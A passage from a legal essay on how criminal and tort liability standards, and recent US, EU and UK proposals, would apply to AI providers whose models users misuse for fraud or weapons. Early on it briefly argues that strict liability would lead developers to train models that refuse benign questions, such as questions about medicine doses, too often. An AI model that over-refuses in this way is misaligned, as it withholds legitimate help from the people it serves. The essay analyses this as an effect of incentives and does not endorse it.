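The first step is weak because a knowledge standard punishes a seller only if he knows his customer's plans, so a seller who never asks is safe. The English scholar Glanville Williams, whom Kadish quotes, accepted that the law of complicity "makes me my brother's keeper" but denied that it obliged him to find out what his brother was doing. A duty to enquire comes from recklessness or negligence, and judges have limited even that duty. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a summary of American law which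 says that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences.

In practice, though, companies also worry that juries may wrongly decide afterwards that they must have known about a crime. Suppose a provider earns $200 a year from each customer and loses $50,000 whenever a jury holds it responsible for a fraudster. If juries always made this mistake, the provider would save money by closing any account with more than a 0.4 per cent chance of belonging to a fraudster, which means closing up to 249 honest accounts for each fraudulent one. If juries made it only one time in ten, the threshold would rise to 4 per cent, or up to 24 honest accounts for each fraudulent one.

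The provider loses $200 when it closes an honest account, but the customer may lose much more. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point against strict liability, a rule that would make developers pay for harm even when they had been careful. If a developer pays whenever somebody misuses an answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, but receives only a fraction of what good answers are worth to everyone else, it will train its model to refuse such questions too often. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably already driven some useful vaccines off the market. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) examines how stricter liability for online platforms affects prices, terms and conditions, business models and investment, including unintended effects.

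This is a good argument against strict liability, and a fairly good one against recklessness. It counts against a knowledge standard only to the extent that juries confuse suspicion with knowledge. Judges can reduce that risk by requiring evidence that a particular employee knew about a particular customer's crime.

The claim that a knowledge rule would stop companies from publishing open weights is weaker still. The rule mostly threatens companies that host their models, so if anything it gives them a reason to publish the weights instead. Ramakrishnan adds that victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker downloaded, whereas a host's logs would show that the attacker used its model.

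A broader rule could discourage the publication of open models, which outside researchers use to study safety and defenders use to find weaknesses before attackers do. Ramakrishnan quotes an American cybersecurity agency's view that, for open security tools, the benefits to defenders outweigh the harm.

### Would a knowledge rule reward ignorance?

Defenders of purpose also argue that a knowledge standard discourages companies from looking for crimes, because what they find could make them liable. Other industries have had this problem. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses "head-in-the-sand" behaviour by firms that are supposed to stop their clients' wrongdoing. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of awkward facts in the Japanese nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, under a system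 that looked compliant on paper.

However, a company that finds a fraudster and closes the account is safe under a knowledge standard, so monitoring is risky mainly for companies that don't act on what they find. Companies also have other reasons to monitor, since fraudsters pay with stolen cards and business customers ask difficult questions about abuse.

A knowledge standard gives companies a reason not to look for crime, and this incentive is most harmful when a company can detect more than it can investigate. If its software flags thousands of accounts a week and its staff can read only hundreds, better software produces more warnings that a prosecutor may one day show to a jury. A purpose standard removes that worry, but only because knowledge alone no longer makes the company liable, so it could read every report and keep every fraudster as a customer.

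### Continuing to serve a known criminal

The main argument for a knowledge standard, which Judge Parker made in *Backun*, is that a seller who knows of the planned crime and could refuse to sell has chosen to help.

One objection is that the supplier may not have done anything new. Hurd and Moore report that the American scholar George Fletcher suggested that a supplier who merely fails to change a regular practice of selling should be treated as having failed to act. The law rarely requires people to prevent other people's crimes. This argument fits a hosted model fairly well, because the service runs automatically and leaving an account open takes no effort.

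But automated help is still an action. Suppose a chemist sets up a machine that posts arsenic to a customer every month for killing rats, and then learns that the customer is poisoning his wife. If the chemist leaves the machine running, most people would say he is still sending the arsenic. The provider's model likewise writes each new letter for the fraudster. The objection works better for a service that only carries messages.

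Hurd and Moore would protect ordinary commerce by adding a "shopkeeper's privilege", a defence separate from the question of what the seller knew or wanted. This would let judges be more honest about their reasoning. To protect shops now, they often have to conclude that a seller who knew all about the crime lacked the right kind of intention. With a separate defence, a judge could accept that the seller knew and ask whether he was trading normally. A legislature could also withdraw the defence for very serious crimes.

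### Indifference and profit

Supporters of a knowledge standard say that a helper who cares only about money can be as bad as one who wants the crime to succeed. Girgis's example is a getaway driver who collects his fee in advance and doesn't care whether the burglary takes place. Under a strict purpose standard, he would not be guilty as an accomplice to the burglary, which seems wrong.

Girgis compares the driver with a cashier who sells a hammer, knowing that the customer will use it to break into a house. The cashier is just as indifferent as the driver, but convicting the cashier of the break-in seems excessive. Girgis's explanation is that the driver gets his fee only if somebody is planning a burglary, so he has a reason to encourage a burglar who loses his nerve, while the cashier gets paid even if the customer decides to hang a picture instead. Girgis would therefore convict a helper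 who intends the principal to form or keep his criminal plan and doesn't expect or intend the plan to fail.

Under this test, the provider in case C is an accomplice, because it would lose its customers if they gave up fraud. The provider in case B is more like the cashier. A prosecutor could object that the user in case B does nothing with his account except fraud and would cancel it if he reformed. Girgis considers a similar objection about the hammer, and answers that the cashier needs the customer to have some use for the hammer, but not a criminal one. That answer also fits a model with many lawful uses.

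The philosopher Gideon Yaffe, whose theory Girgis describes, looks for a state of mind between knowledge and purpose. Someone who intends to do something normally takes steps to bring it about and treats the decision to do it as settled. Yaffe thinks an accomplice's intention needs only the second feature. His theory would cover a manager in case B who reads the report, decides to keep the account, and refuses to reconsider despite the fraud.

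Girgis doubts that anyone can intend a thing without being at all inclined to promote it, and his doubt seems justified for companies. If the minutes read "we considered the fraud and decided to keep the customer", they show that the managers knew of the fraud and made a deliberate choice. It's hard to see what evidence would show that they also intended to aid it, unless the company did something more for the customer. Yaffe's theory would therefore give much the same results in court as a rule about continuing to serve a known criminal.

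### Proving what a company wanted

Another argument for a knowledge standard is that purpose is hard to prove against large companies. These companies spread their decisions among many employees, most of whom have ordinary aims such as meeting a sales target. Few of them will write that they want customers to commit crimes. If prosecutors have to prove purpose, they will therefore lose cases against guilty companies.

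The argument exaggerates how hard it is to prove purpose. The courts in *Direct Sales* and *Grokster* found enough evidence of it in discounts and advertising, and the jury convicted some of the Backpage defendants. A company that only tolerates criminals will usually be acquitted because it lacks the required purpose. Whether indifference should be enough for liability depends on how blameworthy indifference is, not on the difficulty of proof.

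The argument is stronger against a company that wants the criminals' money but takes care to treat them like everybody else. Judges can partly solve this problem by inferring intent from near certainty, as Justice Sotomayor proposed in *Cox*. The more readily they infer it, the less the two standards differ.

### Cheap prevention

The economic argument starts from the fact that a provider can often stop a crime more easily than the police can. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should make gatekeepers liable, meaning people who neither commit misconduct nor mainly profit from it but might be able to prevent it. Kraakman gave four conditions: ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers; the gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to intervene; they can stop the misconduct reliably, even though the wrongdoers can look for help elsewhere; and the law can get them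 to detect it at reasonable cost.

Online fraud easily meets the first condition, since many fraudsters are anonymous and overseas. It has trouble meeting the third, because a fraudster who loses one account can open another with a rival or download a model. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how many honest users the provider's software flags by mistake. Crimes that require a very dangerous ability found in only a few models fit the conditions better, because a criminal refused by one provider has few alternatives.

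Critics also object to gatekeeper liability itself. *Beware of the Watchdog* argues that it can be unfair and have bad consequences, and questions why the law should target intermediaries instead of the wrongdoers. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that firms that police others on the government's behalf may gain a great deal of unaccountable power. A person who can use a useful model only through one company might reasonably want a way to appeal if that company cuts them off.

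Even if all four conditions hold, they justify requiring the provider to take precautions, but not convicting it of the customer's crime. A night watchman who falls asleep has neglected an easy and important duty, and his employer can dismiss him, but he isn't guilty of the burglary.

### Positions between the two

One compromise is to require only knowledge for grave crimes and purpose for the rest, as *Lauria* suggested. In a 1985 case about a prison murder, Judge Richard Posner compared a shopkeeper who sells dresses to a woman he knows is a prostitute with a dealer who sells a gun to a man who has said whom he will kill with it. Convicting the shopkeeper would achieve little, because the woman could easily buy a dress from someone who didn't know her trade, but the threat of convicting the gun dealer might save a life. This is a sensible reason to accept more disruption to trade when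 lives are at stake. Judges would still have to decide whether other crimes, such as emptying a pensioner's bank account, are grave enough.

A more precise rule would make a provider liable if an employee with power to act knows that an identified user is planning an identified kind of crime, and the company keeps helping that user. Companies would know what they had to do and wouldn't have to investigate anyone. Herbert Wechsler, who drafted this part of the Model Penal Code, proposed that knowing help should count only if it was substantial, but he was outvoted. Kadish illustrates the purpose of this limit with the example of a man who shows an arsonist how to fasten the seat belt in a hired car. Anyone could have shown the arsonist that, and punishing the man would achieve nothing. With this limit, a provider might escape liability for polishing a scam letter that any rival could polish,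 but not for detailed help with a weapon that few models can give.

Kadish also asks why the law, which already convicts people who recklessly kill, shouldn't convict people who recklessly help others to kill. Williams thought it absurd to treat a man who rents out a car as an accomplice to arson because he knows the customer might burn something down. Kadish agrees, but he points out that a mere possibility isn't enough for recklessness, and "people aren't all that unpredictable." His more persuasive example is a police officer who leaves a gun unattended in a playground in a violent neighbourhood. Kadish would limit the rule to crimes that a person can commit recklessly, such as manslaughter, so it wouldn't cover fraud. But he advises against a general law of this kind because he thinks America already overuses criminal punishment.

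A lesser offence of facilitation, such as New York's, answers the objection that knowing helpers don't deserve to be convicted of the principal's crime. But it has much the same effect on companies as a knowledge standard, because they can still protect themselves by not looking into what their users do. Kadish also notes that New York's offence doesn't cover someone who offers the means of crime to anyone who wants to take them. It therefore wouldn't cover the officer with the gun or most publishers of open weights.

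Finally, the law could leave the matter mainly to negligence. Ramakrishnan recommends negligence as the basis of American tort law for general-purpose models. He rejects or doubts strict liability, product liability and treating the developer as the model's employer, but he doesn't argue directly against a knowledge standard. If a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet, he thinks the developer shouldn't be liable merely for releasing a model that teaches well. He leaves open how far developers should be liable for other people's misuse, but he calls the view that they never should be indefensible.

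Under a negligence standard, unlike a knowledge standard, a court can weigh a model's benefits against its risks and find a provider at fault for failing to investigate. A provider can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals were equally careless. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which the court found a breach of duty because a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver, even though few tugs carried one.

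The main weakness of negligence is in cases like A and B. American courts usually allow claims for carelessness that causes injury or property damage, but they allow claims for purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A pensioner who loses her savings may therefore have no claim. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to models that behave like human wrongdoers, such as a sales agent that defrauds a customer. The extension would less clearly cover a model that writes letters for a human fraudster.

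### Two hard cases

In the first hard case, a provider hosts its model but deletes every request as soon as the model has answered it, and employs nobody to read them. The provider reasons in a memo that it can't be accused of knowing what it hasn't kept. A user then defrauds several pensioners with letters written using the model.

In the second, a provider's own tests show that its model gives a beginner serious help with making a biological weapon. The provider releases the model to everyone, with safeguards that its staff consider weak. A stranger uses it to make a pathogen and kills 200 people. Such a test result is plausible. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that threshold.

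| Position | Provider without logs | Provider with the weapons test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Not liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Knowledge for grave crimes only | Not liable | Not liable |
| Specific knowledge and continued service | Not liable unless someone identifies the user to the company | Not liable |
| Recklessness, in Kadish's form | Not liable for fraud | Possibly liable for manslaughter |
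| Facilitation, as in New York | Not liable | Not liable |
| Negligence | Uncertain | Probably liable |

The provider that deliberately deleted its logs isn't liable under a knowledge standard. It isn't wilfully blind, because it has no particular user in mind when it deletes the requests. The memo shows that the provider wants to avoid liability, but not that it wants the frauds to succeed. A German prosecutor could use the memo as evidence that the provider accepted the crimes, though the doctrine of neutral acts would probably still protect it.

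Outsiders can sometimes give the company the knowledge it lacks. If a bank sends the company the fraudster's account name and copies of his letters, and the company keeps serving him, the company is in case B. But if the bank has only the letters, the company has no records that would let it trace the account.

Negligence looks more promising for the victims, because a jury can decide whether a careful company would have kept any records. The company could answer that it was protecting its users' privacy, which would be a good reason, but the memo gives a different one. The victims would still have to show that the company owed them a duty to prevent financial loss. They would also have to show that its model wrote the letters, and the company may have deleted the evidence of that.

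Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that take no reasonable steps to discover the harm they cause. That wouldn't help here, because only victims who had already won their case could get the extra damages. A legal duty to keep records would work better. But it would reduce the privacy of many honest users, and a company could avoid it by publishing its model's weights, since it wouldn't receive the requests of people who run the model themselves.

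In the weapons case, the company isn't liable under either the knowledge or the purpose standard, because it knows what its model can do but doesn't know that anyone is planning an attack. A rule that relaxes the standard for grave crimes wouldn't make it liable either, because the rule still requires knowledge of the crime.

Recklessness fits better, because the officer who left a gun in the playground didn't know who would pick it up either. A prosecutor could charge manslaughter, and the jury would have to decide whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable. Even a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people amounts to an average of a thousand deaths. The justification would depend on the model's benefits and on the alternatives. One alternative, which some developers have used, is to release a powerful model first only to selected users, such as organisations that run critical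 infrastructure. The Model Penal Code also punishes recklessly risking a catastrophe, which would not require proof that the company was anyone's accomplice. But its drafters were thinking of things like explosions and poison gas, and a court might not apply it to a model's answers.

A company that expects prosecutors to use its test results against it may test less. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about negligence, because a record of known risks helps victims prove their case and can lead to punitive damages. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) ask whether the dangerous behaviour that testers find creates any legal risk for developers. They oppose both broad immunity and broad liability, and want the law to encourage specific investments in safety. A court can help by treating a failure to test for a well-known danger as carelessness,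 so that not testing carries at least as much legal risk as a bad result.

Damages also deter less when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a company has $5 billion and its model could cause $200 billion of damage. A $10 million safety programme would cut that risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a $50 million one would cut it to 0.5 per cent, and a $200 million one would cut it to 0.1 per cent. Society should want the most expensive programme, because the extra $150 million it costs over the $50 million programme prevents an average of $800 million of damage.

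But the company can lose only its $5 billion. If it has to pay for any disaster, however careful it was, it will choose the cheapest programme, which costs it $60 million on average, including $50 million of expected losses. The other two cost it $75 million and $205 million. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives a better incentive, because a careful company can escape liability. That is true if the court would accept the middle programme, which would cost the company $50 million and leave it with nothing more to pay. If the court rightly insists on the best programme, the company has to spend $200 million to avoid liability, so it would do better to buy the cheapest one and risk being held liable.

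Prison sentences and personal liability don't have this limit, because they still apply to managers after the company goes bankrupt. Ramakrishnan suggests making directors and officers pay personally after a catastrophe if the company never employed independent investigators. He doesn't think this would be enough, and concludes that outside experts or officials need legal power to check a developer's precautions before any harm occurs.

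## Rules that lawmakers have proposed for AI developers

Since March 2026, American politicians have proposed some rules that would protect AI developers from liability for a user's crime and others that would make them liable, in both cases regardless of what the developers knew about the crime. Few of the proposals mention purpose or knowledge, so their effect on a provider often depends on a short phrase or an exception.

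### The White House framework

In a short set of recommendations for a national AI law, published on 20 March 2026, the White House (2026) asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". The recommendation does not mention the developer's state of mind, so on its own it would protect the provider in case C, which advertises to card thieves, as fully as the providers in the other two cases.

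Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, think this could lead to a shield like those that protect gun makers and social media platforms. The platforms' shield, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, is the closer match, because courts have mostly applied it even to companies that knew about unlawful posts. The gun makers' shield at issue in *Smith & Wesson* has an exception for knowing violations.

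However, the framework would let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against developers, including laws to prevent fraud. The law on aiding and abetting applies to everybody, so the two recommendations would conflict if a state charged the provider in case B with aiding a fraud. The provider would argue that the specific rule about third parties overrides the general exception. The more natural reading is that the ban covers only laws written specifically for AI, because it appears in a list of limits on such laws. On that reading, states could prosecute a developer as an accomplice, as they could anyone else, but could not create a special offence for developers.

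Even on the broad reading, the framework would restrict only the states. Federal prosecutors could still charge a provider with aiding wire fraud. Cooper and colleagues call the framework a "legislative wish list", and Congress would have to write the rules.

### Illinois and the recklessness test

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would protect developers from liability based partly on their state of mind. The bill, titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), says the developer of a very large model would not be liable for "critical harms" if the developer "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and had published a safety protocol and a report on its tests.

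A critical harm means death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. It must result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. A fraudster's request for scam letters involves neither, so the bill would not affect any of the three test cases. It would not affect the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits either.

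Under this proposal, if a company's model helped a stranger make a biological weapon, the victims could no longer rely on negligence or product liability to sue the company. They would have to prove at least recklessness.

Even that might not be enough, because the bill defines a critical harm as one "caused or materially enabled" by a model, but the developer loses its protection only if it recklessly *caused* the harm. The company could argue that the stranger caused the attack and that it merely enabled it. This argument again relies on other people's free choices, and it would favour the company in a case where Kadish's example of the gun in the playground suggests that the law should be stricter.

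The conditions about documents are also weak. A developer must have followed its safety protocol before releasing the model, but it doesn't lose the bill's protection if it neglects the protocol afterwards. A developer with a similar protocol can instead agree to follow the European Union's requirements for general-purpose models or let a federal agency evaluate its models. Under a literal reading, either step would satisfy the whole section, including the condition about recklessness, though the drafters presumably meant it to satisfy only the conditions about documents.

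OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). OpenAI said the approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anat Lior, a law professor who studies AI liability, objected that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it does something highly dangerous. American courts do impose strict liability for blasting with explosives, but no settled rule puts releasing a model in the same category. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, made the more persuasive criticism that developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little.

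Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would require developers to publish a public safety and child protection plan and would set up an incident reporting system. According to Munis, developers would also be liable if their model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Munis mentions no required state of mind, so SB 3261 could make developers liable for harm to children much more easily than SB 3444 would make them liable for mass deaths.

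SB 3444 stalled in the Illinois Senate. The General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), lists no committee vote and shows that the Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May. Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which the governor signed in July. The law will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

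### Drafts in Congress

Two days before the White House published its framework, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a nearly 300-page discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act. Despite its title, the draft takes the opposite approach to the White House on liability. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty when their systems cause harm. None of these claims requires proof that the developer knew what a user was planning. The news site MeriTalk reports that chatbot developers would also have to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm connected with how their systems are designed to operate.

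Unlike most American negligence law, the draft covers purely financial harm, which matters for the pensioner in case B. If the provider and the fraudster both contributed to her loss, each could be liable for all of it, so she could collect from the provider even if nobody found the fraudster.

She would still have to show that the system caused her loss through a defect or the provider's carelessness. The provider would argue that a model that writes good letters is no more defective than a ladder that a burglar can climb. In case A, she would do better to challenge the provider's safeguards than the model's writing. If a design is "manifestly unreasonable", the draft would not require a claimant to prove that a reasonable alternative existed. That could help the victims in case C, where the provider sells a model that never refuses.

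Blackburn's draft would also treat deployers who intentionally misuse a system as developers. The news site PYMNTS reports that the draft's right to sue draws on a bill by Senator Dick Durbin. That bill's text, as published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, defines a deployer as anyone who "uses or operates" an AI system for personal or commercial use or for use by others. If the draft uses the same definition, a fraudster who used an AI system would be a deployer, and his victims could sue him as though he had built the model, though doing so would seldom be worth the trouble.

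Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when Barnes & Thornburg described it on 20 March. By 26 March, she had declined to endorse the White House framework.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, would leave liability for misuse almost unchanged. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office includes no rule on whether developers are liable for their users' crimes. The draft would protect outside auditors of large developers from liability for harm caused by a model they have audited.

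The draft would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, but not general laws, common law remedies or laws about how people use or deploy AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that "development" means what a developer does before deployment, and that the override would last three years. A state could still prosecute the provider in case B, because the provider continued the service after deployment. A state would find it harder to enforce a special rule about safeguards on open weights, because the developer has to build those safeguards in before release.

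The draft would also raise the maximum fine for wire fraud from $1 million to $2 million and increase the penalties when the offender uses AI. These changes could also affect a provider convicted of aiding its user's fraud. A House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The sponsors had not formally introduced the draft by 5 June, when DLA Piper described it.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would make the most advanced developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would also let the government block the release of some models and would override state AI laws. Such a duty of care usually means a negligence standard, which would fit the case of the company that released the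 model with weak safeguards against biological weapons. But nobody had published the bill's text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether victims could sue or only the government could act.

### Florida's proposal

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. His office was already investigating OpenAI over the university shooting. Liability could extend to any business that owns, controls or distributes an AI system, including one with practical control over its training or safety settings. Uthmeier said the company that built such a product "is not a bystander". In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court had decided that the social media companies were essentially bystanders.

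The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that Uthmeier's office did not specify what knowledge, intent or involvement prosecutors would have to prove. Perry (2026) adds, in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*, that nobody had drafted the legislation yet. When Uthmeier asked at the press conference about executives' intentions and "how aware were they" of the crimes, he was describing his investigation, not the proposed legislation.

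According to Espy, the proposal would focus on what AI systems do and say. Taken literally, that approach could make a company guilty whenever its model helped with a crime, even if no employee had heard of the user. The provider in case A would then commit an offence each time one of its few thousand fraudsters received a usable letter. Better safeguards could reduce the number of offences, but the provider could never be sure of reaching zero.

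Supporters might compare the model to an employee, since American companies are already criminally liable for many crimes that their employees commit at work. But for most offences the prosecution must show that some employee had a guilty mind, so a statute that treated the model's words as the company's act would have to specify whose mental state counts. If Florida required a manager to know about the user's plan, the statute would cover case B but not case A, and would close the gap left by the state's present purpose standard. If Florida kept that standard, the statute would add little except new penalties.

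Those penalties could include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that a court could also suspend a company's activity in the state, and that legislators will not consider a bill before their regular session in March 2027 unless there is a special session. If Congress has adopted the White House framework by then, the Florida statute would be an obvious candidate for preemption, because it would be an AI-specific law that penalises developers for other people's crimes.

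### Europe's rule for hosts

Under article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024, a company that stores information for its users is not liable for illegal content if it has no "actual knowledge" of it, or if it acts quickly to remove the content once it knows. For damages claims, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Losing this protection does not by itself make the host an accomplice, which is a question for national law. In Germany, a prosecutor would still have to prove conditional intent and deal with the doctrine of neutral acts.

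In 2021, in a case about YouTube and a file-sharing service, the EU's Court of Justice held that an operator loses the protection only if it knows of specific illegal acts by its users, and that general awareness is not enough. This standard would protect the provider in case A but not the one in case B. A sufficiently clear notice, such as a bank's report naming the fraudster's account, can give a host this knowledge. Article 7 also protects hosts that voluntarily look for illegal content in good faith, which partly answers the worry that a knowledge standard rewards companies for not looking.

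The Act's protection for hosts fits AI providers badly, because it covers information that a user provides and asks the host to store. A model's answer comes from the provider's own system, so the provider probably can't claim the protection for a letter its model wrote. The provider has a better claim for saved conversations, uploaded files, and chatbots that users build and share on its service. Sites such as Hugging Face, which store models that other people upload, are much more clearly hosts. A company that only publishes its own weights on its own website is not storing them for anyone else.

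If saved conversations count, article 18 could matter more than the protection. It requires a host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety to inform the police promptly. In Europe, a provider whose investigators had reached the conclusion the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs describe would then have had to report the user, whether or not *Tarasoff* applied.

### Britain's offence for image generators

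In early 2025, British ministers proposed an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI image generator "made or adapted" to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. They included it in the Crime and Policing Bill, which the House of Commons passed in June 2025.

These words describe the tool, so a prosecutor would not have to identify a user or wait for anyone to make an image. The offence therefore resembles the "tailored" route to liability in *Cox*, and applies even to a maker who is indifferent to how the tool is used. It would suit the darknet add-on files for image models. By contrast, Florida's HB 1159, which the governor signed in March 2026, makes it a crime to create the images with AI.

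The British offence would probably not cover an ordinary image model that a criminal misuses, because the model is capable of that use but was not made for it. Someone who removes a model's general refusals has adapted it, but prosecutors would have to show that he adapted it for that use.

### How the proposals would decide the test cases

The table lists the rules roughly from the narrowest liability to the widest. SB 3444, SB 3261, the Senate talks and the British offence don't cover fraud, so their rows show what would happen if lawmakers applied the same test to it. "Protected" means the rule blocks liability. A provider that loses protection may still win under ordinary law. The Digital Services Act row assumes the provider counts as a host.

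| Rule | What exposes the provider | Case A: unknown fraudsters | Case B: known fraudster | Case C: advertises to card thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, read broadly | Nothing under state law | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| British image generator offence | Making or adapting the tool for the crime | Not liable | Not liable | Liable if it adapted the model for fraud; advertising alone may not be enough |
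| Great American AI Act | No rule of its own, so existing law applies | Not liable as an accomplice | Depends on whether the court requires knowledge or purpose | Liable |
| Digital Services Act | Knowing of specific illegal content and not acting quickly | Protected | Loses protection | Loses protection, because it actively promotes the illegal use |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly, or lacking the safety documents | Probably protected if its safeguards are reasonable | Probably loses protection | Loses protection |
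| Senate talks | Probably carelessness | Depends on its safeguards | Probably liable | Liable |
| Illinois SB 3261, rule on harm to children | The model causing the harm | Possibly liable | Probably liable | Probably liable |
| Blackburn's draft | Carelessness, a defective product or a broken warranty | Liable if careless safeguards caused the loss | Probably liable | Liable |
| Florida's proposal | Not specified | Liable if the chatbot's part in the crime is enough | Liable unless the final text requires purpose | Liable |
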